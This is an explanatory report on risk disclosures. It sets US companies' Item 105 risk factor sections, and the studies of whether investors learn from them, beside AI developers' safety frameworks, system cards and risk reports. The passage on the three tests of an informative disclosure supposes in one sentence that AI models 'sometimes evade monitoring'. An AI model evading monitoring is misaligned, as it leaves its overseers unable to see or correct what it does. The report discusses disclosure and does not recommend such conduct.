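# Risk disclosures in corporate filings and AI safety documents: what they contain and whether they inform readers

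## What risk disclosures are and how to judge them

A risk disclosure is a statement in which an organization describes, for outsiders, harm that could come to it or that it could cause. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States publish these statements under the heading "Risk Factors" in their official filings. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems have more recently begun to publish safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, which discuss the dangers of those systems. The corporate and AI documents developed separately and for different readers, but in both cases the company knows more about the danger than the reader does and also chooses the words. Critics say that both kinds of document mainly satisfy rules or protect the companies that write them, while defenders say that a careful reader can learn a good deal from them. To judge between these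 views, a reader needs to know what each document has to contain and needs a definition of "informative" that can be tested against evidence.

### Risk factors in company filings

A risk factor is a passage in a company filing that describes something that could harm the company or the value of its securities, such as its shares and bonds. Investors find risk factors mainly in Form S-1 and Form 10-K. A company files Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, before it first sells shares to the public. The main part of the form is the prospectus, a document for prospective buyers, which must include risk factors, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Risk Factors*. Form 10-K is the annual report of a US listed company, and its risk factors make up Item 1A, right after the description of the business.

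Risk disclosures first appeared in prospectuses. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, traces the practice to 1964 SEC guidance that advised sellers of "speculative" securities to summarize the main dangers in a series of short paragraphs. The SEC required this for all offerings in 1982 and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, who was a commissioner in 2005 and now chairs the SEC, said in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that he and his colleagues had expected perhaps two or three pages on what keeps management awake at night. He said the risk factors are now, on average, one of the longest sections of Form 10-K.

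Smaller reporting companies, broadly those with less than $250 million of shares held by outside investors, may omit risk factors (Item 1A) from Form 10-K, according to the SEC's compliance guide *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*. The exemption does not cover the prospectus in Form S-1. In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the SEC estimates that about 44 percent of the companies that report to it can use the lighter rules for smaller companies, including this exemption. The changes proposed in that document would raise the share to about 81 percent. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expects the final rules of the SEC's wider program in early 2027.

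Companies that must write the section follow Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies disclose outside their financial statements. FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* (2025) gives the current wording, which the SEC last amended in 2020. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it, or in the securities on offer, speculative or risky. It must organize the discussion logically under headings, give each risk a subcaption that adequately describes it, and explain concisely how the risk affects the company or the securities. The discussion must be in plain English.

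In Item 105, the SEC also discourages disclosing risks that could apply to any company. A company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". The discussion can be any length, but if it runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages, in bullets or numbered statements, near the front of the document.

Item 105 does not require a company to say how likely a risk is, put a dollar figure on it, or rank it against the others. Companies generally list risk factors in order of importance anyway, according to the SEC's guide to reading a 10-K. The SEC also warns there that in practice the section covers the risks and not what the company does about them. A reader who wants to know whether a company backs up its data or carries insurance against lawsuits will often have to look elsewhere in the filing.

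### What "material" means

Item 105 does not define "material," and the usual definition comes from a dispute over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries from its founder and his family, and five of National's nominees joined TSC's ten-member board. Later that year the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve an exchange of their shares for National's securities. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, had left out facts about National's control of TSC and how good the terms were.

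A court of appeals sided with Northway on several of the omissions, treating as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court found this standard too low. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, but Northway did not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. In wording that lawyers still quote, the Court also described the test as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the missing fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

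The facts of the case show how the total mix works. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board, but it prominently disclosed National's 34 percent stake, the absence of any other holder with more than 10 percent, and the names and positions of the five nominees, including the president. Given those disclosures, the Court concluded that reasonable minds could differ on whether the missing title was important, and it refused to decide the point without a trial. It added in a footnote that omitting the stake and the nominees would have been misleading as a matter of law. Both sets of facts bear on who controlled TSC, but a shareholder who had read the rest of the document would have learned less from the president's title than from the stake and the nominees.

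The Court wrote its test for shareholder votes, but the SEC's 2026 proposal cites the case, through the later decision *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), for the standard that governs disclosure under the securities laws generally. Under that standard, a fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account.

The Supreme Court had a practical reason for rejecting "might". If companies faced liability for leaving out trivial facts, it reasoned, frightened managers could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Atkins used the same passage in January 2026, when he ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, as the law firm Jones Walker reports in *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026). The length of risk factor sections today makes it doubtful that the higher standard has prevented this. A lawyer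 who is unsure whether a risk is material can easily include it to be safe, and cautionary wording can also bring legal protection.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

AI developers have no shared equivalent of Item 105, and their documents vary more in name and format than company filings do. Three types are relevant to this report.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, when it will act on them, and how. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards. For example, a developer might state in its framework that if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, it will restrict who can use the model and guard it more closely against theft. The developer publishes the framework before the models it will cover and revises it from time to time. Because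 the developer says what it will do before any particular product is waiting for release, readers can use the framework to judge what it later does.

A system card is a developer's report on an AI model or system at release, with its test results and safeguards. The format grew out of the model card, a short description of a machine-learning model and its proper uses, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a 2018 preprint and presented at a conference in 2019. The new name reflects a broader subject, since the model is only the trained program, while the system is everything a user meets, including the interface, the filters and the connections to other software. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare the model to an engine and the system to the car. They credit Meta with formalizing the argument that a document on the model alone is not enough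 because risk arises in the whole system.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat sort the contents of a system card for organizations that are deciding whether to adopt an AI system. A card covers the system's intended and prohibited uses, the model and its data, evaluation results, and known limitations and biases. They consider the limitations the most actionable part, because a buyer who knows where a system fails can add a check there, such as having a person review the output before anyone acts on it.

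Published cards vary considerably, though. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers safety tests before and after release and evaluations by two outside groups, METR and Apollo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 has long sections on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and ties its safety tests to the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta has published 22 system cards, many of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Microsoft publishes comparable material in "Transparency Notes", and Google has kept the name "model card". Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider this lack of a standard structure a defect because it makes products harder to compare. They are concerned with procurement, but the criticism applies equally to readers who want to know which developer's models are more dangerous.

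A risk report, the newest of the three, gives a developer's judgment of the overall risk from its models and the reasons for it. Developers publish one on a schedule or after a significant change. Unlike a system card, which covers one product, a risk report has to consider several models together, along with their safeguards and how those safeguards could fail, and reach a conclusion such as "low but not negligible". It is useful to readers mostly for its reasoning, because someone who disagrees with the conclusion can look for the step where the argument goes wrong.

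The documents are most useful when read together. In the hacking example, a reader would find the threshold in the framework, see in the system card which hacking tests the developer ran and how close the model came to the threshold, and then check whether those results support the risk report's conclusion. This comparison can expose gaps, such as a promised test that the developer skipped or a threshold that it reworded between editions of the framework.

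The table sets the risk factor section beside these documents.

| Document | Intended reader | Whose losses count | Legal basis | Must anyone outside check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor section | Investors | The company's and its investors' | Item 105, for Form S-1 and most larger companies' Forms 10-K | No auditor has to attest to it; SEC staff review filings and may comment |
| Safety framework | The public, governments, the developer's own staff | Anyone whom a severe AI accident or misuse could hurt | Voluntary at first; recent AI laws require one from some large developers | No general duty |
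| System card | Customers, researchers, the public | Users and third parties | Voluntary at first; recent AI laws require similar reports from some large developers | No general duty; some developers invite outside testers |
| Risk report | The public, governments, researchers | Society at large | Mainly the developer's own policy | No general duty |

The difference in whose losses count shapes the text more than the others do. Suppose that a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. A safety framework or system card would focus on the harm to patients, while a risk factor section would focus on the harm to the company, such as lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and would mention the patients only to explain those losses. A company could therefore give two honest accounts of the same event that hardly overlap.

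The last column also needs a caution. Form 10-K contains an auditor's work, and at larger companies the auditor also attests to management's assessment of its controls over financial reporting, but none of this work gives an opinion on the risk factors. The SEC's staff can send a company written comments on its filings, and larger companies must disclose material comments that stay unresolved for long. This review is a real check on the document, but a much weaker one than an inspection inside the company to find out whether the risks are as described.

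### Three tests of an informative disclosure

"Informative" can easily become a word of vague praise. A stricter usage is to call a disclosure informative when it tells one discloser from another, changes a reader's estimate of a risk, or matches later events. An invented sentence of a very familiar type shows what each test involves:

"We may experience cyberattacks that could disrupt our operations and harm our reputation."

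A reader can quickly check whether the sentence distinguishes one company from another by putting a different company's name at the top of the page. The sentence would be just as true of a bank, an airline or an AI developer, so it is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in almost any company's filing. Readers could not use it to sort companies by risk.

Whether the sentence changes a reader's estimate depends on what the reader already believed and on how much more often companies in danger print it than safe ones do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies will suffer a serious attack next year, so a reader who knows nothing else puts each company's chance at 10 percent. The sentence appears in the filings of 99 of the 100 companies that will be attacked and 882 of the other 900. Among the 981 companies that print it, the chance of an attack is 99 in 981, or 10.1 percent,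 so reading it barely changes the estimate. Its absence would change the estimate more, because one of the 19 companies that leave it out will be attacked, or about 5 percent.

A company might add to the sentence that intruders got into its billing system last March and that it has not yet replaced the system. Only 50 of the 1,000 companies have anything like this to report, and 20 of those 50 will suffer a serious attack. A reader who sees the longer version should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a serious attack from 10 percent to 40 percent. The added detail justifies the higher estimate only because companies at low risk seldom have such a thing to report. Details that low-risk and high-risk companies could supply equally well, such as the address of a data center, would make the text more specific without changing the estimate.

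The remaining test is whether the disclosure matches later events, which takes time and many companies to check. No single outcome could prove the invented sentence wrong, because "may" is compatible with both an attack and no attack. But a researcher can compare outcomes between companies that published a warning and companies that did not. In the made-up population, 40 percent of the companies that reported the break-in later suffer a serious attack, compared with roughly 8 percent of the rest, and a study of reasonable size would detect that difference. For the bare sentence, the rates are 10 percent and 5 percent, but one of the groups has only 19 companies, so the difference could be due to chance.

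A disclosure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Investors may sell because of a new warning that turns out to predict nothing, so the text changed their estimates without matching events. A warning may also predict trouble quite well without changing investors' estimates, because they ignore it or have already learned the same thing from the newspapers. If every AI developer made an identical admission that its models sometimes evade monitoring, the admission would not help readers tell developers apart, but it could greatly change the estimates of a reader who had assumed otherwise. Evidence on one test is therefore weak support for a claim about the others.

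Legal materiality does not settle whether a disclosure is useful. Cyberattacks are plainly important to investors, but a sentence about them can still be useless to anyone who reads it. The idea in *TSC* closest to the tests is the total mix, because it starts from the information the reader already has.

The same tests apply to AI documents, but the third is harder to use for the worst harms in a safety framework. Cyberattacks on companies are common enough that a researcher can check warnings against outcomes within a few years. Developers hope that the worst AI harms will never happen even once, and a year without one could mean that a developer judged the danger correctly or that it was lucky. For these risks, the third test has to rely on smaller events that do occur, such as whether outside testers later confirm the weaknesses a system card reported or find ones it missed.

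## The case that corporate risk sections inform investors

Defenders of the risk factor section can argue that the law should require it because market pressure is not always enough to make companies disclose their risks. Companies with good news about their risks have reason to publish it, and investors may infer bad news from other companies' silence. Two papers by economists, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), show when this pressure leads to full disclosure without a rule. Many corporate risks do not meet those conditions.

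### Why companies do not volunteer their risks

Suppose ten companies are worth $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $100 million, and differ only in their hidden risks. Investors know the range but cannot tell which company is which, so if none discloses its risks, they pay the average, $55 million, for each. The five companies worth $60 million or more then gain by proving their value. Once they do, investors know the others are worth at most $50 million, and lower their price for each to $30 million, the average of the remaining five. The companies worth $40 million and $50 million then disclose too, which lowers the price of the rest to $20 million. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst company has not disclosed, and investors can infer that it is worth $10 million.

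The argument has five premises:

- The company knows how risky it is, and investors know that it knows.
- The company can prove what it discloses. It may keep quiet, but it cannot get away with a false statement.
- Disclosure costs the company nothing.
- Investors notice silence and assume the worst.
- Managers want investors to value the company as highly as the facts allow.

These premises are close to true for some facts. A company with little debt can point to its audited accounts, and a company that refused to show its accounts would alarm investors. The premises fit the risk of a serious cyberattack less well, mainly because nobody can prove how large that risk is. A company with excellent security can write that a serious breach is unlikely, but a company with poor security can copy the sentence. Investors may not learn for years which company was right, so they should ignore the sentence.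 The secure company then gains nothing by publishing it, investors can't infer anything from a company's silence, and the unraveling never starts. Managers may also not know how good their own security is. A company might then be silent because it doesn't know its risk, and investors would be wrong to assume the worst.

Disclosure can also hurt a company, because competitors and attackers can use a frank account of its weaknesses. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that this kind of harm stops the unraveling partway. Suppose that company values are spread evenly between zero and $100 million and that disclosure costs a company $10 million. If every company worth less than *t* million dollars stays silent, investors will pay *t*/2 million for a silent company. A company worth exactly *t* million gets *t* − 10 by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent, which are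 equal when *t* is 20. Companies worth less than $20 million therefore stay silent, and investors cannot tell the best of them from the worst.

If investors' suspicion of companies that stay silent doesn't push those companies to disclose their risks, a rule requiring every company to do so could give investors information that the market would not. Before the SEC's 2005 rule, some companies already included risk factors in their annual reports, partly for legal protection. Others did not, and investors' suspicion had evidently not been strong enough to make them.

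Item 105 can make a company write about cyberattacks, but the rule doesn't give readers a way to check what the company says. Defenders can reply that an admission needs less proof than a boast, because a sound company has little reason to invent a break-in. They can also point to the threat of lawsuits. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) notes that investors may sue if managers leave out a material risk that later comes true, and that a generic list may not protect managers. In one such suit against Credit Suisse, the plaintiffs relied heavily on an SEC comment letter that criticized the bank's 2007 annual report, including its risk factors. The bank settled for $70 million in 2011. Data are needed to determine whether these pressures are enough to produce useful text.

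### Why a correlation is not enough

The obvious study, comparing what companies write with how risky they are, would not by itself show that investors learned anything from the text. Suppose heavily indebted companies write more about debt and also have more volatile share prices. The text then distinguishes one company from another, which is one test of an informative disclosure. But investors may have learned nothing from it, because they can read the debt on the balance sheet. The share price might behave the same way without the risk section.

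Volatility could also lead to more risk disclosure, as when a company's lawyers add warnings after a bad year in the market. Or an outside event could cause both the added text and the volatility. After a large hurricane, for instance, insurers add paragraphs about storms and their share prices swing.

The SEC could have settled whether risk sections inform investors with an experiment, by requiring randomly chosen companies to publish one and comparing their share prices with those of other companies. Instead, it imposed the rule within about a year on nearly all companies except the smaller ones. Researchers have therefore had to look for substitutes for random assignment, and the value of each study depends largely on how good its substitute is.

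### Risk language and share prices

Campbell and colleagues began with 44,998 annual reports filed from 2005 through 2009 and dropped the roughly one-fifth that were in plain text, which their software could not scan reliably. They counted the words associated with risk in the risk factor section of each remaining report. They sorted these words into financial risks, tax risks, legal risks, other risks to the whole economy, and other risks particular to the company.

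Companies that looked riskier before the filing, on measures that did not depend on the text, used more risk language. The topics also matched the companies' risks. Companies with more financial risk, for example, gave a larger share of the section to it. This is good evidence against the claim that every company prints the same list. The match is fairly coarse, though, because 69 percent of the risk words in an average section fell into the two leftover categories.

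To test whether the risk sections gave investors new information, Campbell and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted how much risk language each company would publish. The model accounted for about 80 percent of the variation, and they treated the rest as unexpected. The shares of companies with unexpectedly heavy risk language were more volatile after the filing and had a higher beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Their returns in a short window around the filing were also lower than overall market movements would predict.

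The bid-ask spread, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices for a share, was narrower after filings with more surprise language, once the researchers adjusted for the rise in risk. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. The narrower gap therefore suggests that the filings spread knowledge more evenly among investors, even as they came to see the companies as riskier.

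The price fall around the filing is the strongest of this evidence, because there is little time for other events to affect the price. Higher volatility in the following months is weaker evidence, since it may come from the trouble managers foresaw rather than from the disclosure. But an annual report releases a lot of information at once, so other news in it may have caused even the immediate price fall. The researchers adjusted for earnings surprises, changes in analysts' forecasts and the risk language elsewhere in the report, but they could not adjust for anything unmeasured.

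Campbell and colleagues' results are averages, so they don't show that every risk section is informative. Their paper quotes a passage in which the gun maker Remington Arms warned of weather and "other Acts of God". They accept that critics who want more specific text may be right, and argue only that the sections are informative despite their flaws.

As a substitute for an experiment, Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual risk disclosures and investors' risk perceptions*, compared each company with itself a year earlier. This removes the effect of anything stable about a company, such as an inherently dangerous line of business. They searched whole annual reports, from years before and after the mandate, for sentences containing any of 20 risk keywords, chosen after reading 100 random reports. When the number of such sentences rose, the company's share price became more volatile, its shares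 traded more, and analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts varied more widely.

Kravet and Muslu also separated changes that a company shared with its industry in the same year from company-specific changes, and found weaker associations for the company-specific ones. They took this as some support for the critics' view that company-level text is often boilerplate. The finding also weakens the main result, because a hurricane or a new regulation would increase warnings across an industry, and investors would already have heard about either one.

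The two studies also found different effects of risk text. Kravet and Muslu found more disagreement among analysts, while Campbell and colleagues found a smaller gap between informed and uninformed investors. Both can be true, since people who have read the same warning may still differ about how much it matters. Still, "informative" is used for quite different effects in this literature.

Companies have to update their risk factors in quarterly reports only when those factors have changed materially, so the updates help isolate new information. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found significantly lower abnormal returns around the filing date for companies that published updates. Bad results in the same report could also lower returns, but readers at least know that the company thought something had changed. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and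 the Variance Risk Premium* examined the individual risk factors that companies add or delete, and found that larger changes were associated with a lower premium for bearing uncertainty about volatility.

### The price of insuring a company's debt

The most thorough attempt to separate the effect of the text from that of the underlying risk uses credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays the seller a fixed premium, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company goes bankrupt, misses a payment or suffers another event named in the contract. At a spread of 1 percent, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year.

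In a model by Darrell Duffie and David Lando, part of the spread pays the seller for the chance that the company defaults, and the rest pays for the seller's uncertainty about how close the company is to insolvency, which imperfect accounts don't show exactly. Risk factors could therefore narrow the spread by reducing that uncertainty, or widen it by raising sellers' estimate of the chance of default.

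Chiu, Guan and Kim (2017), in *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps*, examined 535 companies from 2003 through 2007, with 3,570 quarterly observations before each company's first mandatory risk section and 3,934 after it. They measured the spread, which is the yearly cost of insuring a company's debt, on the first trading day after each filing. Spreads were 8.7 percent lower after the mandate, controlling for debt, profitability, credit rating, share volatility and an estimate of default risk. Debt that had cost $100,000 a year to insure would have cost about $91,300. When they analyzed changes in the variables instead of their levels, the drop was 17.5 percent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

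Spreads, the price of the insurance, rose with the length of the risk section and the number of risk words, especially words about financial risk and dangers particular to the company. Chiu and colleagues conclude that investors use the text when they price the insurance. The two-part model can explain both this rise and the fall in spreads after the mandate, since having a risk section at all could reduce doubt while a longer list of dangers raised the expected chance of default. But a model that can explain both rises and falls is easy to confirm, so the researchers' case that the mandate reduced doubt depends mostly on when and where the fall occurred.

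On those points they have a good deal of evidence:

- The fall was larger for companies that had not published risk factors voluntarily before, as it should be if new information caused it. This difference became weaker when the researchers simplified their model.
- A company's first mandatory risk section had about five times the effect of its later filings.
- Spreads also fell within the three days centered on the filing.
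- US companies' spreads fell relative to those of similar Canadian companies, which the rule did not cover.
- When the researchers pretended that the rule had begun a year earlier, in fiscal 2004, they found no effect.

The way spreads vary with contract length also fits this explanation. Doubt about today's accounts should matter most for insurance over the next year or two, because a company's fortunes can change completely over ten years. In Duffie and Lando's model, clearer accounts therefore lower all spreads but make them rise more steeply with length among shorter contracts. Chiu and colleagues found this pattern after the mandate, and a general fall in the price of risk would not obviously produce it.

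The cause of the fall remains somewhat uncertain. The SEC introduced the risk section as part of a larger reform of securities offerings, and a comparison with Canada cannot separate the effects of one part of that reform from another. The paper also acknowledges that its estimate of default risk is imperfect, so some of the fall may reflect companies that had become safer in ways the estimate missed. Institutions do most of the trading in this market. It is impressive that such well-connected investors seem to have learned something from a public document, but this does not show that an ordinary shareholder would.

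### Tax warnings and the taxes companies later paid

Prices show what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. To check whether a risk section matches later events, a researcher needs an outcome that appears clearly in the company's accounts. Most risks don't produce one, because the damage from, say, losing a customer is spread across many lines of the accounts. Taxes are an exception, since companies report how much tax they pay in cash.

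*Tax-related mandatory risk factor disclosures, future profitability, and stock returns* (Campbell, Cecchini and colleagues, 2019) counted tax words in the risk sections of profitable companies from 2005 through 2010 and followed the companies' tax payments for up to three years. The average company used 12 such words in 2005 and 17 in 2010. Companies with more tax language went on to pay less tax, although one might expect more warnings to precede larger bills. A one-standard-deviation increase in tax language, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with a cash tax rate about 1 percent lower, a difference of $1.6 million on average.

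The researchers' explanation is that tax planning creates both the savings and the risk. A company that moves profits to a low-tax country has to warn that the authorities may object, but on average it still benefits overall. Companies with more tax language later had larger settlements with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, which suggests that the warnings reflected real risks. Investors seem to have understood that the savings outweighed those risks on average. The same increase in tax language was associated with share returns 4.2 percent higher in the year that included the filing, and the researchers found no delayed rise in later years, which would have suggested that investors were slow to understand the disclosures.

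The risk disclosures predicted later outcomes, but in the opposite direction from what a reader who took each warning at face value would have expected. The statistical support is only moderate. The estimate for total cash taxes in the first year can't be reliably distinguished from zero, and the result for share returns barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance. The sample includes only companies that survived long enough to report later taxes. According to the paper, the findings may not apply to other kinds of risk.

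The share-price results could still reflect tax planning that investors had learned about elsewhere, although the researchers adjusted for many of its visible signs, such as foreign operations and past tax rates. *Using narrative disclosures to predict tax outcomes* partly avoids this problem by testing whether text improves forecasts. It reports that the topics discussed in annual reports substantially improved predictions of tax outcomes, including for cases the researchers had not used to build the model. Analysts often failed to use this information well. The useful passages were spread throughout the annual reports, so the result is better evidence that company text in general is informative than that the risk section is.

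### What happens when the wording converges

Much of this evidence is old. The filings in the first study by Campbell and colleagues end in 2009, and Chiu and colleagues' main sample ends in 2007. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang point out in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that most academic evidence comes from before the financial crisis, and suggest this may be one reason academics have a better opinion of risk factor disclosures than regulators do. The age of the data matters because companies can copy one another's filings, so text that distinguished companies in 2006 may no longer do so.

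In *Empirical evidence on the consequences of competition-related 10-K language*, Miihkinen measures how much US listed companies wrote about competition anywhere in their annual reports, using 25,039 annual observations from fiscal 1996 through 2009. The study then compares this with how closely each company's share returns tracked its earnings. If two companies both report a dollar of unexpected profit per share and one share price rises more, investors have given that company's profit more weight.

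When a company wrote more about competition, investors gave more weight to its current earnings, but its share price reflected less of its future earnings. Miihkinen interprets this to mean that the disclosures helped investors understand this year's profit and see that competitors might take away next year's. Both effects varied in strength with the company's size, growth prospects and profitability.

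Over the period, companies' language about competition became more alike. The effect on future earnings weakened and then disappeared, while the effect on current earnings persisted. This is roughly what should happen if investors had been using the language to judge which companies faced the most dangerous competitors, because similar language makes companies harder to tell apart.

As in similar studies, investors could have learned about the competition from other sources, with the text only reflecting what they knew. The study also covers whole annual reports, mostly from before the risk factor mandate. Still, the fading is hard to explain if the wording never mattered, unless competition itself became easier to judge without it. The fading also fits with Hope, Hu and Lu's finding in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016) that markets react more to filings with more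 specific risk factors. The study's result suggests that investors can learn something from a company's account of its risks, but that a mandatory section could lose much of its value as companies settle on the same safe wording.

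## The case that corporate risk lists are written for legal protection

Using the same safe wording as other companies can help a company in court, so companies have a reason to use it even if investors learn nothing from it. Many critics think legal protection is the main purpose of the risk factor section. In 2005, Atkins expected the section to be two or three pages long. In his February 2026 speech, he called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) quotes a partner at a national law firm who said that every Form 10-K contains boilerplate to make the risk factors "as all-encompassing as possible". James Deeken, a securities lawyer, admits that he doesn't try to read the disclosures of companies whose shares he owns.

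Atkins does not blame the length on Item 105, which already discourages generic risks. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary of any risk factor section over 15 pages. Some companies may have cut their text to avoid writing one, but Atkins said many more kept the long text and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew. Companies that write far more than the rule requires presumably benefit from doing so. Atkins left open whether the main purpose of risk factors is to inform investors or to defend against lawsuits, and suggested different reforms for each case. But he named two legal protections that could explain the length.

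### How a warning protects a company

Suppose a company forecasts that its sales will rise by 20 percent. Sales fall, the share price drops, and shareholders sue, claiming that the forecast misled them. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed before Congress acted, the company can answer that it published the forecast with meaningful warnings. If the court finds the warnings adequate, it treats the forecast as immaterial, because a reasonable investor would have read the two together. In a leading case from 1993, a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to bonds for the Trump Taj Mahal casino. In the prospectus, the issuer said it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also warned at length that it might not.

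Congress put a similar protection into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it worried that lawsuits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. The Act's safe harbor shields forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, from liability if the company identifies them as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make actual results differ.

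The safe harbor is valuable largely because it can end a lawsuit early. As Cazier and colleagues explain, a judge who finds the warnings adequate will typically dismiss the claim without asking what the managers knew. A company with inadequate warnings may still win, but the court can look into the managers' state of mind, and the company may have to provide documents and testimony at great expense.

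Courts have also made the protection easy to use. Nelson and Pritchard (2014) explain in *Carrot or Stick?* that a company can publish its warnings once in an SEC filing and refer to them in later press releases and investor calls, so one list can cover a year of forecasts. The list doesn't have to include the particular risk that made a forecast wrong.

Congress's official report on the 1995 bill stated that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice", and courts have denied protection to warnings that were cursory, too cryptic for an average investor to understand, or unchanged while the risks changed. But the Act does not define "meaningful", so the outcome depends heavily on the judge.

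The safe harbor also excludes statements made in an initial public offering, so a company filing its first Form S-1 must rely on the older doctrine. In either case, a long list also helps guard against lawsuits over omitted risks, especially after widely publicized incidents, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*.

### Why lists grow and seldom shrink

Adding a warning rarely exposes a company to liability. The law firm Katten, in *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, quotes a federal court that in 2024 called decisions upholding fraud claims based on the text of a risk warning "relatively uncommon". Companies can face liability mainly when they describe a risk as hypothetical after it has already occurred.

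In a made-up example, a lawyer revising a furniture maker's annual report is deciding whether to add a general paragraph about earthquakes. She estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an earthquake will hurt sales and lead to a lawsuit over the company's forecasts. A lawsuit that survives the early stage would cost $20 million, and she thinks the paragraph would raise the chance of early dismissal from 50 to 60 percent. The paragraph is worth 0.001 × 0.10 × $20 million, or $2,000 a year. Drafting it costs $1,000 of her time, so she adds it.

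A year later the company closes its only warehouse in an earthquake zone, and the chance of such a lawsuit falls to 1 in 100,000. The paragraph is now worth only $20 a year, so the lawyer would not bother to write it today. She leaves it in anyway, because that costs the company nothing. If she deleted it and an earthquake then hurt the company, the shareholders' lawyers could show the court the old paragraph and ask why it disappeared.

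Her calculation leaves out the readers' time. If 5,000 people a year each spend 20 seconds on the paragraph, that adds up to almost 28 hours, which the company doesn't pay for.

The calculation would also come out differently for a more revealing warning, which usually costs the company more. Suppose the furniture maker buys all its varnish from one factory on a fault line. If disclosing this lowers the company's $1 billion market value by 0.1 percent, its shareholders lose $1 million, far more than the $2,000 a year that the general paragraph was worth. The lawyer may still decide that the company has to disclose the problem, because leaving out a material risk is dangerous too.

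Keith Higgins, when he headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, tried to reassure lawyers that it was "perfectly all right" to remove immaterial or outdated text, the law firm Akin Gump reports in *SEC Director of Corporation Finance Discusses Disclosure Effectiveness*. But he was speaking only for himself, and a shareholder can still sue a company that followed his advice.

### Whether companies that fear lawsuits write more

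If companies write risk factors for protection in court, those most likely to be sued should write the most. The difference should have been clearest before the 2005 mandate, when companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports. To test this, Nelson and Pritchard estimated each company's yearly chance of facing a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many shareholders, mainly from its size and the trading record of its shares. The chance averaged 13 percent for the tenth of companies at highest risk but less than 4 percent for the next tenth, so most companies had little reason to worry.

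They then randomly sampled 181 companies that had been in the top tenth at least once from 1996 through 2004 and 112 that had never ranked above the sixth tenth, and followed both groups' annual reports through 2010. The table shows the typical company in each group.

| | High risk of a lawsuit | Low risk of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Words of risk factors before the mandate | Rose steadily from 265 in 1996 | Never above 600 |
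| Words of risk factors, 2005–2010 | About 5,400 | About 2,600 |
| Similarity to the previous year's text, all years | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The similarity score is the number of three-word sequences found in both years' texts, divided by the number found in either. Identical texts score 1, and risk factors from two different companies typically scored about 0.01. So both groups reused most of their text each year, but the high-risk companies revised theirs more. The high-risk companies' risk sections were also a little easier to read before the mandate, although by a standard formula, a reader would need more than 20 years of schooling to understand the typical section in either group.

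After 2005, the gaps between the groups in copying and readability largely disappeared, though the high-risk companies continued to write more. Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies added text when their risk of a lawsuit rose, but saw no sign that they removed any when it fell. The evidence for the additions is only moderately strong, but the pattern is consistent with companies writing risk lists for legal protection.

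Companies that attract lawsuits may write more because they face more dangers. Nelson and Pritchard adjusted for size, growth and several other differences, and found that a company's estimated risk of a lawsuit was only weakly correlated with the later volatility of its shares. This makes the alternative explanation less likely without ruling it out. Fear of lawsuits also cannot explain everything, because companies with a low risk of being sued had little to gain in court and began to write thousands of words only in 2005, when the SEC required it.

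### What judges and SEC staff accept

Fear of lawsuits would improve risk factors if judges and SEC staff enforced the official guidance, which asks for concise text about the particular company. To examine whether they do, Cazier and colleagues first classified the reasons in 409 published rulings on requests to dismiss lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Judges found the warnings adequate in 264 rulings and inadequate in 145.

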